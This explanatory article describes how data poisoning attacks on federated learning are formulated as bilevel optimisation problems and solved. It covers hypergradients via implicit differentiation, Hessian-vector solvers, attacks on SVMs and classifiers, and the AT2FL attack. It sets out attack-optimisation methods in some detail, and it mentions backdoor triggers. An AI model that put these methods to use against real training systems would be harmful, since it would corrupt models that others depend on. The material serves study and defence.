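# How attacker and defender objectives are differentiated in data poisoning attacks on federated learning

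## What do the attacker and the defender each optimise?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices. Each phone, hospital or bank trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server combines the changes and sends back the updated model. Uses include next-word and emoji prediction in Google's keyboard Gboard, personalisation of Apple's Siri, and credit rating for small firms at the Chinese bank WeBank (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*).

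In federated learning, the server never sees the data that devices train on. This protects privacy, but it also lets a participant damage the shared model by training on corrupted examples, because nobody checks the data. Crude data poisoning is easy, but to do it effectively an attacker has to predict how training on each candidate set of corrupted examples will change the model, and training is itself an optimisation problem. A defender looking for the safest way to combine updates has a similar difficulty, because a defence has to be judged by how it performs against attackers who have adapted to it. Both sides therefore have to solve one optimisation problem that contains another, and doing so with gradients, the standard tool of machine learning, requires the derivative of one side's loss through the other side's response.

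### One training round

The aim of federated learning is to find the model parameters $w$ (the numbers that training adjusts) that minimise the average of $L(D_i, w)$ over all clients. Here $D_i$ is client $i$'s dataset, and $L(D, w)$ is the loss, meaning the average error, of the model with parameters $w$ on a dataset $D$.

Training proceeds in rounds, which Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, set out as follows. At round $t$ the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current global model $w^t$. Each honest client improves this model on its own data by one or more steps of stochastic gradient descent, that is, small moves against the slope of the loss as estimated from random batches of examples. It then returns an update $g_k^t$. A malicious client returns an update too, of whatever kind suits it. The server combines everything it receives with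 an aggregation rule, here written Aggr, and takes a step of size $\eta^t$:

$$w^{t+1} = w^t - \eta^t\,\mathrm{Aggr}(g_1^t, \dots, g_m^t).$$

The new shared model $w^{t+1}$ goes out to clients in the next round.

The simplest aggregation rule is the average, which was the only one deployed applications used at the time of *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), according to that paper. A single extreme update can shift an average substantially, so researchers have designed more robust rules. For instance, the trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values in each coordinate before averaging, and norm bounding shrinks any update whose length exceeds a threshold. Both work best when honest updates resemble one another. Honest updates often differ, however, because one person's messages or one hospital's patients are unlike another's. Data whose distribution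 differs between clients are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), and they make an unusual honest client hard to tell from a dishonest one.

### Kinds of attack

A malicious client can corrupt either its training data or the update it sends to the server. In data poisoning, it alters the inputs, labels or both in some of its training examples and then trains as instructed, so its update is correctly computed from corrupted data. In model poisoning, it corrupts the update directly. A model poisoning attacker is at least as powerful as a data poisoning attacker, since training on poisoned data is one way to produce a bad update.

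It is unclear whether attacking the updates is strictly more powerful than attacking the data. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved that any attack on the updates can be reduced to an attack on the data, provided that the system is personalised (each participant ends up with their own model) and meets a standard guarantee of learning accurately from enough honest data. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the proof is constructive and that the resulting attacks succeeded against federated linear regression and classification. The theorem does not show that the two kinds of attack are interchangeable in the ordinary setting, where everyone shares one model and the server may limit how much data a client contributes.

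Attackers also differ in what they want. An untargeted attack lowers the model's performance in general, so its objective is a high average loss. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this availability poisoning, and other authors call it "indiscriminate" poisoning. A backdoor attack makes the model err only on inputs that carry a chosen trigger. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign bears a particular sticker. Li and colleagues define the backdoor attacker's objective as a low loss for the shared model on a dataset whose inputs carry the trigger and whose labels the attacker chooses. Some targeted attacks use no trigger and aim at a few particular inputs.

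The goals differ in how visible success is. NIST points out that ordinary performance measures usually reveal an availability attack, because accuracy falls, whereas a good backdoor leaves accuracy on clean inputs roughly unchanged. The goals differ less mathematically. Each gives the attacker a different function to optimise, but in every case that function depends on a model that somebody else will train.

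### Leader and follower

This situation has the same general form as one the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied in 1934, in which two firms sell the same good at a price that falls as their joint output rises. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, calculates that each firm earns a profit of 1/9, in suitable units, if they choose their output at the same time. If one firm commits first, knowing how the other will react, it produces 50% more and its profit rises to 1/8, while the other firm cuts back and earns 1/16. Costs and demand are the same in both cases, so the difference in profits comes from the order of play.

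The player who commits first is the leader, and the player who responds optimally to that commitment is the follower. If the leader controls $x$ and wants a low value of $\ell$, and the follower controls $y$ and wants a low value of $f$, the leader's problem is

$$\min_{x}\ \ell(x, y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad y \in \arg\min_{y'} f(x, y'),$$

where "arg min" stands for the set of values at which the minimum occurs. This is a bilevel problem: one of its variables must itself solve a second, inner optimisation problem. The leader may equally well be maximising, as an attacker usually is.

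A minimax problem is the special case in which both levels use the same function and the players pull it in opposite directions:

$$\max_{x}\min_{y}\ \ell(x, y).$$

The game is zero-sum because whatever one player gains, the other loses. Zero-sum games are the simplest kind of strictly competitive game, a class in which one player's payoff is a negative multiple of the other's plus a constant. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not be opposed.

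In a bilevel problem, unlike a minimax problem, the leader's loss can depend on which of several equally good responses the follower chooses. In an example from Salas, the leader minimises $|x| + y$ while the follower picks $y$ between 0 and 1 to minimise $-xy$. The follower chooses 0 when $x$ is negative and 1 when $x$ is positive, but at $x = 0$ every $y$ is equally good for the follower, and the leader's loss could be anything from 0 to 1. Authors handle such ties by convention. Under the optimistic convention, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the leader's best choice is $x = 0$. Under the pessimistic convention, the follower breaks ties against the leader, and the problem has no solution because the leader can get ever closer to a loss of 0 through smaller negative values of $x$ but never reach it. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, observe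 that the pessimistic version in effect adds a third level, because the leader must also work out which of the follower's best responses gives it the highest loss.

Bilevel problems are hard to solve even when there is a single best response. They are NP-hard even when every function in them is linear, so no known algorithm solves all of them in polynomial time. In practice, most work on poisoning uses gradient ascent to find a good attack, without proving that no better one exists.

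### The standard poisoning problem

In data poisoning the attacker leads. The poison is in place before training ends, and the learner responds to it by training. With $D_{\text{train}}$ for the clean training data, $D_p$ for the poison and $D_{\text{val}}$ for a clean validation set, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, write the problem of an untargeted attacker as

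$$\max_{D_p}\ L(D_{\text{val}}, w^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w} L(D_{\text{train}} \cup D_p,\ w).$$

The inner line describes ordinary training, in which the learner, unaware of any attack, fits the model to all its data, both clean and poisoned. The outer line measures how badly the resulting model performs on clean data. The validation set stands in for the test data, which an attacker can rarely see. In a federated system, $D_{\text{train}}$ is spread across the honest clients, and the compromised clients hold $D_p$.

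The problem has to limit the amount of poison, or the attacker could swamp the clean data. Lu and colleagues cap the number of poison points, by default at 3 per cent of the size of the training set. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, fix the number of points and their labels and let the attacker choose only the features, each between 0 and 1. Their attacker maximises the loss on the clean training data instead of on a validation set, which makes little difference to the structure of the problem. They also add a penalty on large coefficients to the learner's objective but not to the attacker's, because it is part of the training procedure and has no bearing on whether the attack succeeded. This penalty guarantees that the learner has exactly one best response, so there are no ties to break, but the same guarantee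 does not hold for neural networks.

The same template covers other goals. For a targeted attack, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, change the outer objective so that the attacker minimises the loss on one chosen image paired with the label the attacker wants for it. They regard data poisoning in general as a bilevel problem, and treat methods that avoid solving it directly as heuristics.

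In all these versions the two players optimise different functions. The attacker's loss covers only clean data, while the learner's covers both clean data and poison. The standard problem is therefore bilevel and general-sum. It would become a minimax problem only if the attacker maximised the learner's own training loss, including the loss on poison. That loss is a poor measure of damage, because a model can have a high loss on a few absurd training points and still perform well on clean data.

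Calling the learner a player may seem odd, because it neither knows nor reasons about the attacker. Salas mentions a reading that fits better here, in which the problem is the leader's alone and the inner level is just the leader's model of how the other side will behave.

### Who moves first

The defender can also move first. A server that chooses an aggregation rule must expect attackers to study the rule and adapt to it, so in the design of robust defences the defender leads and the attacker follows. In Li and colleagues' game, the defender commits to a policy for aggregating updates and cleaning the model after training, chosen to do well against attackers who respond to it.

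Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, study a version simple enough for the follower's response to have a formula. The learner commits to a linear predictor $w$. A data provider sees $w$ and shifts each feature vector $x_i$ so as to move the prediction towards a value $z_i$ that the provider would prefer, paying a cost of $\gamma$ times the squared size of the shift. The best response changes the prediction from $w^\top x_i$ to

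$$\frac{w^\top x_i + \alpha z_i}{1 + \alpha},\qquad \alpha = \frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma},$$

a weighted average of the honest prediction and the one the provider wants. A predictor with large coefficients gives the provider more leverage, and a learner who leads can take this into account when choosing $w$. A learner who follows cannot, as the data are already fixed by the time it trains.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the order matters by running their attack on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, once with the attacker leading and once with the defender leading. Accuracy fell by 2.79 percentage points with the attacker leading and 2.56 with the defender leading for logistic regression, by 1.50 and 1.06 for a small neural network, and by 1.11 and 0.47 for a convolutional network. All of these drops are small, and the order hardly mattered for logistic regression. For the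 convolutional network, however, having the defender lead more than halved the damage, even though the defender had no dedicated defence.

The order of play also determines which derivative is needed. An attacker who moves first has to differentiate through the learner's training, while a defender who moves first has to differentiate through the attacker's best response. These functions have different properties, so a theorem proved for one order need not hold for the other.

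### An example with one number

A model with a single parameter $w$ is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that the honest clients' data pull $w$ towards 0, and that the attacker controls one poison point $x$ with weight 0.1. The learner minimises

$$\tfrac12 w^2 + 0.05\,(w - x)^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w + 0.1(w - x) = 0$, and so

$$w^* = \frac{0.1\,x}{1.1}.$$

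At $x = 2$ the trained model is $w^* = 0.182$, which federated training approaches over successive rounds. If the server starts from $w = 0$ and takes steps of size 0.5 along the combined gradient, the first three rounds give 0.100, 0.145 and 0.165.

The attacker wants a high loss on a target client whose data centre on 1, namely

$$\tfrac12 (w - 1)^2.$$

For simplicity, the target client takes no part in training, so its data serve as the validation set. The poison carries about 9 per cent of the total training weight to make the arithmetic easier to see, but this is far more than most real attackers could achieve. For systems with thousands to billions of clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues take 0.1 per cent of clients as a practical figure for data poisoning.

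| Poison $x$ | Trained model $w^*$ | Target client's loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.182 | 0.698 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.182 | 0.335 |
| 2.1 | 0.191 | 0.327 |

An attacker who starts at $x = 2$ helps the target client instead of harming it, because the poison pulls the model towards that client's data. If $x$ must lie between −2 and 2, the best attack is $x = -2$. In the reversed game, the server first caps the size of $x$, and the attacker then chooses the most negative value allowed. Lowering the cap from 2 to 1 would reduce the target's loss from 0.698 to 0.595.

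Now suppose the attacker, still at $x = 2$, uses a gradient to find the way to −2. The function to differentiate is $\tfrac12(w - 1)^2$, which does not contain $x$. With $w$ held fixed, its derivative with respect to $x$ is zero everywhere, so a gradient method that used this derivative would never change $x$. Yet the last two rows of the table show that changing $x$ does change the target's loss, because it changes the retrained model. In the standard problem, too, $D_p$ enters $L(D_{\text{val}}, w^*)$ only through $w^*$. Lu and colleagues note that simple methods which alternate gradient steps for the two players therefore get a gradient of zero for the attacker. The attacker needs the hypergradient, which includes the effect that passes through the learner's response. Every method for optimising poison has to compute the hypergradient, approximate it or avoid the need for it.

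With only one number to choose, the attacker can get around this easily by changing $x$ slightly, retraining, and measuring the change in the loss, as the table shows between 2 and 2.1. But in the MNIST experiments, 3 per cent of the training set is 1,260 images of 784 pixels each, or close to a million numbers. Changing them one at a time would require training the model about a million times for a single step.

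## How does implicit differentiation give the attacker's gradient?

An attacker can avoid the million retrainings by using one trained model to work out how a retrained one would differ. Training stops where the learner's loss is flat, meaning that no small change in the parameters would lower it. If the attacker changes the poison slightly, retraining must stop where the new loss is flat, and this condition determines how far and in which direction the parameters move. Implicit differentiation calculates that movement from the flatness condition.

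### From the optimality condition to the hypergradient

The learner's training loss is $f(x, w)$, the loss the attacker wants to raise is $\ell(x, w)$, and $w^*(x)$ is the model that training produces when the poison is $x$. The gradient with respect to the model parameters $w$ is $\nabla_w$. The Hessian $\nabla_{ww} f$ contains the second derivatives of $f$ with respect to $w$. The matrix $\nabla_{xw} f$ contains the mixed second derivatives, with one row for each number in $x$ and one column for each parameter, and $\nabla_{wx} f$ is its transpose.

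Training ends where the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla_w f(x, w^*(x)) = 0.$$

This is true for every $x$, so the left-hand side stays at zero as $x$ varies, and its derivative with respect to $x$ is zero as well. The poison affects the left-hand side directly, because it appears in the training loss, and also indirectly, because it changes $w^*$. Adding the two effects gives

$$\nabla_{wx} f + \nabla_{ww} f\,\frac{dw^*}{dx} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dw^*}{dx} = -(\nabla_{ww} f)^{-1}\,\nabla_{wx} f.$$

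That is the learner's response. The chain rule then carries it into the attacker's loss:

$$D_x\ell = \nabla_x \ell - \nabla_{xw} f\,(\nabla_{ww} f)^{-1}\,\nabla_w \ell,$$

with every derivative taken at $w^*(x)$. This is the hypergradient. In the standard poisoning problem $\nabla_x\ell$ is zero, so only the second term is left. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, call such problems "pure-response". Their own subject is hyperparameters, which are settings (such as the strength of a penalty) that training leaves fixed. The mathematics is the same, except that they want the validation loss to fall.

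Reading the second term from right to left, $\nabla_w\ell$ is the direction in which the attacker wants to move the parameters, and $\nabla_{xw} f$ measures how much changing each number in the poison changes the training gradient for each parameter. The inverse Hessian between them converts that change in gradient into a change in the trained parameters. The same change in gradient moves the parameters much less where the training loss curves steeply than where it is nearly flat, because the rest of the data hold them in place.

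In the one-number example, the learner's gradient is $1.1w - 0.1x$. The Hessian is therefore 1.1 and the mixed derivative is −0.1, which makes the response $0.1/1.1 = 0.0909$: raising $x$ by 1 raises the trained parameter by 0.0909. At $x = 2$ the trained parameter is 0.182, where the slope of the target client's loss is $0.182 - 1$. Hence

$$D_x\ell = (0.182 - 1)\times 0.0909 = -0.0744.$$

The gradient is negative, so the attacker should lower $x$. Retraining at $x = 2.1$ and dividing the change in loss by 0.1 gives −0.0740, which differs slightly from the gradient because the loss curves over that step. Five steps of gradient ascent with a step size of 10 take $x$ from 2 to the best attack, −2.

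### What the derivation assumes

The implicit function theorem justifies these steps. Suppose $\nabla_w f$ is zero at some pair $(x, w)$, $f$ has continuous second derivatives nearby, and the Hessian at that point is invertible. Then, close to that point, exactly one smooth function $w^*(x)$ passes through it and keeps the gradient at zero, and its derivative is the response above. The theorem covers only small changes in the poison, so the derivative may not predict where a large change takes the model.

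Many training losses are not smooth, but methods that use second derivatives can still work on them. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, tested a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss consists of two straight pieces that meet at a corner. They used second derivatives to predict how the loss on a test image would change if they removed one training image and retrained. The predictions were much too large. When they rounded off the corner only to compute the derivatives, without changing the model, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.95.

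If the Hessian has no inverse, the training loss has no curvature in some direction, so the zero-gradient condition no longer determines how the parameters respond. A squared penalty on the parameters fixes this for convex models because it adds the same positive curvature in every direction. The implicit function theorem requires a zero gradient but not a minimum, so the formula can also be evaluated at a saddle point of a nonconvex loss, where its result does not describe how a learner that minimises the loss would respond.

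The remaining assumption is that training has reached the optimum exactly. In practice it never quite does, but the resulting error can be calculated.

### Early attacks on convex models

The first attacks of this kind targeted learners for which the assumptions hold or nearly hold. Goldblum and colleagues observe that the early bilevel attacks all required an inner problem with an exact solution. For convex models, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions provide that solution. These conditions extend the requirement that the gradient be zero to problems with constraints, and an attacker can differentiate them in the same way.

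*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) applies implicit differentiation to the support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest margin it can. At the optimum, training points well clear of the margin have no influence on the model, and points that violate the margin have a fixed maximum influence. Only the points exactly on the margin have an influence that varies. As long as no point changes group, a small shift of the poison changes the solution smoothly, and that change can be found by solving a linear system with about one equation per point on the margin. The formula fails when a point changes group, so the attack moves the poison in small fixed steps and updates the exact solution after each.

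They tested the attack on pairs of MNIST digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images and a single poison image. The poison started as an ordinary image with the wrong label, and gradient ascent then altered its pixels. In the runs they show, the error rate rose from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent, well above the error caused by the wrong label alone. The effect is large for one image, but the training set was tiny and the attacker knew all of it. Lu and colleagues later held the poison at 3 per cent of the training set and found that the attack became less effective as the set grew.

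Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, generalised the approach to any learner with a convex and sufficiently regular objective, provided that the attacker changes continuous quantities and not, say, class labels. They replaced the inner problem with its KKT conditions, which turns two nested problems into one constrained problem, and used the implicit function theorem to get the gradient. Their attacker aims for a particular model and incurs a penalty for altering the data. Since that penalty depends directly on $x$, the first term of the hypergradient is not zero here.

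In one test, Mei and Zhu's attacker altered data on 1,600 wines so that a support vector machine would predict quality almost entirely from alcohol content. The gradient method reached the target model with an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simple rule that moved each wine to the nearest position consistent with that model. In another test, the attacker made a logistic regression spam filter ignore the word "credit" with an effort of 232, compared with 390 for deleting the word's counts from the data. These figures are better evidence that the gradient finds efficient changes than that the attack is a practical threat, because the attacker could alter every training example, which no client in a federated system can do.

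Koh and Liang reached the same formula using influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s to find unusual data points. An influence function measures how the fitted parameters would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. This change is minus the inverse Hessian times that example's gradient. Applied to a small change in an example's features, the influence function gives the same response $dw^*/dx$, and Koh and Liang point out that their attack is mathematically equivalent to the two earlier ones.

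Koh and Liang trained Inception v3, an image classifier, to tell dogs from fish. They froze all of the network except its last layer, which reduces training to logistic regression on fixed features and keeps the inner problem convex. Before the attack, the model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They could flip the prediction on 57 per cent of those 591 by altering one of the 1,800 training images, and the change was too small to show in an ordinary 8-bit image file. Altering two training images raised the share to 77 per cent, and altering ten flipped all but one prediction. They altered the training set separately for each test image, so no single poisoned dataset caused all of these errors. They expected the attack to become harder with more training data. They noticed that the alterations, although invisible in the pixels, were large in the network's final features, where a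 defender might detect them.

### Solving one linear system

Forming and inverting the Hessian of a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. The Hessian has 61 million entries for Koh and Liang's logistic regression on MNIST, which has 7,840 parameters, and a trillion for a network with a million parameters.

Nobody needs the inverse itself, however. The hypergradient contains only the product of the inverse Hessian with the single vector $\nabla_w\ell$, and that product is the solution $v$ of

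$$(\nabla_{ww} f)\,v = \nabla_w \ell, \qquad\text{after which}\qquad D_x\ell = \nabla_x\ell - \nabla_{xw} f\,v.$$

Starting the multiplication from $\nabla_w\ell$ requires solving only one linear system, however many numbers the poison contains. Computing the full response $dw^*/dx$ first would require solving one for each number.

The attacker can also solve the system without writing down the Hessian. For any fixed vector $u$, the product $(\nabla_{ww} f)\,u$ is the gradient of the number $\nabla_w f\cdot u$ with respect to $w$, and standard machine-learning software computes it in about the same time as an ordinary gradient. Differentiating $\nabla_w f\cdot v$ with respect to $x$ instead gives $\nabla_{xw} f\,v$. Researchers mostly use one of two solvers with these Hessian-vector products.

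Conjugate gradient solves the system by minimising $\tfrac12 v^\top(\nabla_{ww} f)v - v^\top\nabla_w\ell$, whose minimiser is the solution $v$ when the Hessian is positive definite. Each iteration uses one Hessian-vector product, and the search directions are chosen so that later steps do not undo earlier ones. In exact arithmetic the method finishes in at most $p$ iterations, and a good approximation usually takes far fewer.

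The Neumann series is the matrix version of the geometric series:

$$(\nabla_{ww} f)^{-1} = \alpha\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\,(I - \alpha\nabla_{ww} f)^j .$$

The user stops after a fixed number of terms, and each term requires one more Hessian-vector product. In the one-number example with $\alpha = 1$, the successive estimates of 1/1.1 are 1, 0.9, 0.91 and 0.909, which give hypergradient estimates of −0.0818, −0.0736, −0.0745 and −0.0744. If the curvature were 2.5 instead of 1.1, the sums would oscillate by growing amounts and never converge. Choosing $\alpha$ small enough relative to the largest curvature prevents this, but *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023) lists the need to tune $\alpha$ carefully as a weakness of the method.

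Stopping after the first term ignores the Hessian, which saves computation but can get the direction of an effect wrong. When Koh and Liang left out the inverse Hessian for a model that distinguished 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a particular test 7, but many of them actually made it harder to recognise.

How fast the solvers converge depends on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues, 2020) gives error bounds that each iteration multiplies by about $(\sqrt\kappa - 1)/(\sqrt\kappa + 1)$ for conjugate gradient and $(\kappa - 1)/(\kappa + 1)$ for the fixed-point method, which is another form of the Neumann series. With $\kappa = 100$, these bounds guarantee a hundredfold reduction in error after 38 iterations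 of conjugate gradient and 231 of the fixed-point method.

Total computation also depends on how much data each step uses. Conjugate gradient goes through the entire training set at every step, whereas a Neumann series can use a single random example. Koh and Liang found the single-example version significantly faster. On MNIST, they got accurate results from 50,000 single-example Hessian-vector products, which is less than one pass through the 55,000 training images. Lorraine and colleagues also preferred the Neumann series, because it is more stable than conjugate gradient on large neural networks. They used it to tune millions of hyperparameters with only a few times the computation and memory of normal training.

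Implicit differentiation needs little memory because it uses only the final model and a few vectors of the same length, no matter how many steps training took. Differentiating through the training steps themselves (unrolling) normally requires storing all of them. However, *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that the implicit formula does not depend on how training reached its end point, so it cannot directly give a gradient for quantities such as the learning rate. This limitation matters little to an attacker who controls only data.

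Implicit differentiation remains difficult for large models. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) compares solvers on problems for which the exact Hessian is known. With a fixed number of iterations, the errors of both conjugate gradient and the Neumann series grew rapidly as the number of parameters rose relative to the number of examples. KFAC, the paper's alternative, replaces the Hessian with a structured approximation that takes little compute to invert. Its errors were orders of magnitude smaller, but the test favoured KFAC because the true Hessian had exactly the structure it assumes. *Your Hypergradient is Skewed* (November 2026) still described multiplying the inverse Hessian by a vector as the bottleneck, and approximated the product with a truncated Neumann series.

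### How errors reach the gradient

A computed hypergradient is wrong for two reasons: training stopped before reaching $w^*$, and the solver stopped before reaching $v$. Grazzi and colleagues proved a bound on the combined effect. If $\rho_t$ is the relative error of the model after $t$ training steps and $\sigma_k$ is the relative error of the linear solve after $k$ iterations, then

$$\text{error in } D_x\ell\ \le\ C_1\,\rho_t + C_2\,\sigma_k .$$

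The two errors add, so reducing one does not remove the other. For example, an exact linear solve still gives the wrong gradient if the model is only partly trained. The constants depend on $\mu$, the smallest curvature of the training loss. As $\mu$ shrinks, $C_2$ grows like $1/\mu$, and $C_1$ can grow like $1/\mu^2$ because an error in the model also changes the Hessian, and inverting a nearly singular Hessian magnifies that change. Nearly flat directions in the loss also slow the solver.

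The one-number example shows the first kind of error. After one, two and three rounds of training, the formula gives −0.0818, −0.0777 and −0.0759 instead of −0.0744. The error falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, and the sign is always correct. This is an easy case because the Hessian is 1.1 everywhere, so only $\nabla_w\ell$ is inaccurate.

Grazzi and colleagues found that conjugate gradient gave the most accurate hypergradients on average across four kinds of synthetic problem, followed by the fixed-point method and then unrolling. More accurate hypergradients did not always lead to a better final result. In a task similar to data poisoning but intended to help the model, they optimised the pixels of ten training images, one for each class in the Fashion MNIST clothing dataset, so that a linear model trained only on those ten would classify the rest of the dataset well. Test accuracy was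 about 84 per cent whichever method they used.

### A poisoning experiment with a strongly convex learner

In an actual attack, accurate inner calculations seem to matter more. Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023), in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, poisoned a linear classifier trained on MNIST with a squared penalty in its loss. The loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning its curvature never falls below some positive amount, so there is one optimum and the Hessian always has an inverse.

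Grazzi and colleagues compared six methods for optimising a poisoning attack, all based on implicit differentiation. The training set had 45,000 images and the validation set 15,000. The attacker tried to maximise the loss on the validation set by adding noise to 9,000 randomly chosen training images, with a limit on the length of each noise vector. This meant choosing about 7 million numbers. They allowed each method 2 million single-example gradients and Hessian-vector products, equivalent to about 44 passes through the training set, and tried 200 random choices of step sizes and iteration counts for each. They then trained a fresh model on each poisoned dataset and measured its accuracy, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

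| Method | Training steps per poison update | Linear-solver steps per poison update | Test accuracy, best setting (%) | Mean of ten best settings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochBiO | 418 | 2,477 | 76.8 | 80.0 |
| Amigo | 155 | 155 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| BSGM (the paper's own) | 287 | 287 | 78.1 | 80.9 |
| ALSET variant, full training set | 1 | 1 | 83.0 | 86.1 |
| ALSET variant, random batches | 1 | 1 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
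| ALSET | 1 | 85 | 90.9 | 91.0 |

The step counts are those of each method's best setting. The three methods that took hundreds of steps on both the model and the linear system before each change to the poison did far more damage than those that took a single training step. The order among the top three is not settled, since StochBiO does the most damage on the best setting and Amigo does the most on the average of ten. ALSET took 85 solver steps but only one training step per update, and its attack was weak, as the additive bound would suggest. The methods also differ in how many examples they average over. Switching the one-step variant from random batches to the full training set lowered accuracy from 90.8 to 83.0 per cent, which is more than half of the gap to the best method.

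In Grazzi and colleagues' table, the strongest and weakest attacks differ by 14 percentage points under the same noise limit and computing budget. The total damage is unknown because they do not report the accuracy of a model trained on clean data. The attacker had much better conditions than a federated system would offer. It could corrupt 20 per cent of the training images, far more than a real attacker is likely to control, and it computed its gradients from the whole training set, most of which a malicious client would never see.

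## What changes when training is spread over many clients?

Implicit differentiation needs the curvature of the whole training loss at the point where training stops. No single client in a federated system can compute this curvature, because it depends on every client's data. Federated training also affects the derivative an attacker needs because clients join and leave, each trains on its own data for a while, and the server may discard some of what they send.

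### An attack on linked models

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning*, made an early attempt to adapt the bilevel attack to federated learning. Their method, AT2FL, targets a system that Smith, Chiang and colleagues (2017), in *Federated Multi-Task Learning*, designed for non-IID data. In this system each client $\ell$ has its own linear model $w_\ell$, but clients with similar data can learn from one another. Training minimises

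$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_i L(w_\ell^\top x_\ell^i,\ y_\ell^i) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{tr}(W\Omega W^\top) + \lambda_2\|W\|^2,$$

where $x_\ell^i$ and $y_\ell^i$ are the features and label of client $\ell$'s $i$-th example, and the columns of $W$ are the clients' models. The matrix $\Omega$ has one row and one column per client and describes how the clients are related. The middle term adds up $\Omega(t,s)\,w_t^\top w_s$ over all pairs of clients, so a negative entry $\Omega(t,s)$ rewards clients $t$ and $s$ for having similar models.

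Training alternates between $W$ and $\Omega$. With $\Omega$ fixed, the clients improve $W$ using their own data. With $W$ fixed, the server re-estimates $\Omega$, for which it needs only the models. To split the first step among the clients, Smith and colleagues rewrite it in terms of dual variables, one number $\alpha_\ell^i$ per training example, which measures how hard that example pulls on the models. Each model is then a weighted sum of examples from every client:

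$$w_t = \tfrac12\sum_s K(t,s)\sum_i \alpha_s^i\,x_s^i,\qquad K = (\lambda_1\Omega + \lambda_2 I)^{-1}.$$

$K(t,s)$ measures how strongly client $s$'s data affect client $t$'s model. When it is not zero, an attacker can damage client $t$ without touching client $t$'s data.

Sun and colleagues distinguish attacks by whether the attacker can poison its targets' data. A direct attack poisons the data of the clients the attacker wants to harm. An indirect attack poisons only other clients' data and relies on the links between models to harm the targets. A hybrid attack combines the two. In all three, the attacker maximises the targets' loss on their clean data, keeps the poison's labels fixed, and adjusts its features within a limit on their length. In each iteration, the clients update their dual variables, the server recomputes $W$ and $\Omega$, and the attacker moves every poison point one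 step along the gradient.

### What AT2FL's gradient leaves out

The gradient starts from the chain rule. The derivative of target $t$'s loss with respect to a poison point $\hat x_s^i$ at client $s$ is the slope of the loss in $w_t$ times the response of $w_t$ to the poison. For squared loss on the target's $j$-th example, the slope is $2r\,x_t^j$, where $r$ is the model's prediction minus the true label. For the response, Sun and colleagues use

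$$\Omega(t,s)\,\Delta\hat\alpha_s^i,$$

where $\Delta\hat\alpha_s^i$ is the latest change in the poison point's dual variable.

Differentiating the weighted sum for $w_t$ gives a longer expression, even with $\Omega$ held fixed:

$$\frac{dw_t}{d\hat x_s^i} = \tfrac12 K(t,s)\,\hat\alpha_s^i\,I\ +\ \tfrac12\sum_\ell K(t,\ell)\sum_j x_\ell^j\left(\frac{\partial\alpha_\ell^j}{\partial\hat x_s^i}\right)^{\!\top}.$$

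The first term is the effect of moving the poison point while every example's weight in training stays fixed. The second term accounts for retraining, which changes the weight of every example, clean or poisoned, at every client. AT2FL has no counterpart to this second term, where the inverse Hessian of the full implicit derivative would appear.

A small example shows what this can do. Suppose one client has a clean example with feature 1 and label 1, and a poison example with feature $\hat x$ and label −1. It minimises

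$$\tfrac12(w-1)^2 + \tfrac12(\hat x w+1)^2 + \tfrac12 w^2,$$

which gives $w = (1-\hat x)/(2+\hat x^2)$. The poison point's dual variable is $\hat\alpha = -1-\hat x w$, and it equals the first term of the derivative here. The attacker wants $w$ to be as low as possible.

| Poison $\hat x$ | Trained model $w$ | Derivative with pulls held fixed | True derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.333 |
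| 2.73 | −0.183 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.167 | −0.333 | 0.019 |

The best attack is $\hat x = 2.73$, which gives $w = -0.183$. An attacker who holds the pulls fixed would keep raising $\hat x$ beyond this point, because its gradient omits the learner's reaction, which makes larger values counterproductive. If $\hat x$ is limited to 4, this mistake weakens the attack only slightly, to $w = -0.167$. Without any poison, $w$ would be 0.5. A crude gradient can still find a strong attack when a limit on the poison keeps $\hat x$ from growing too large.

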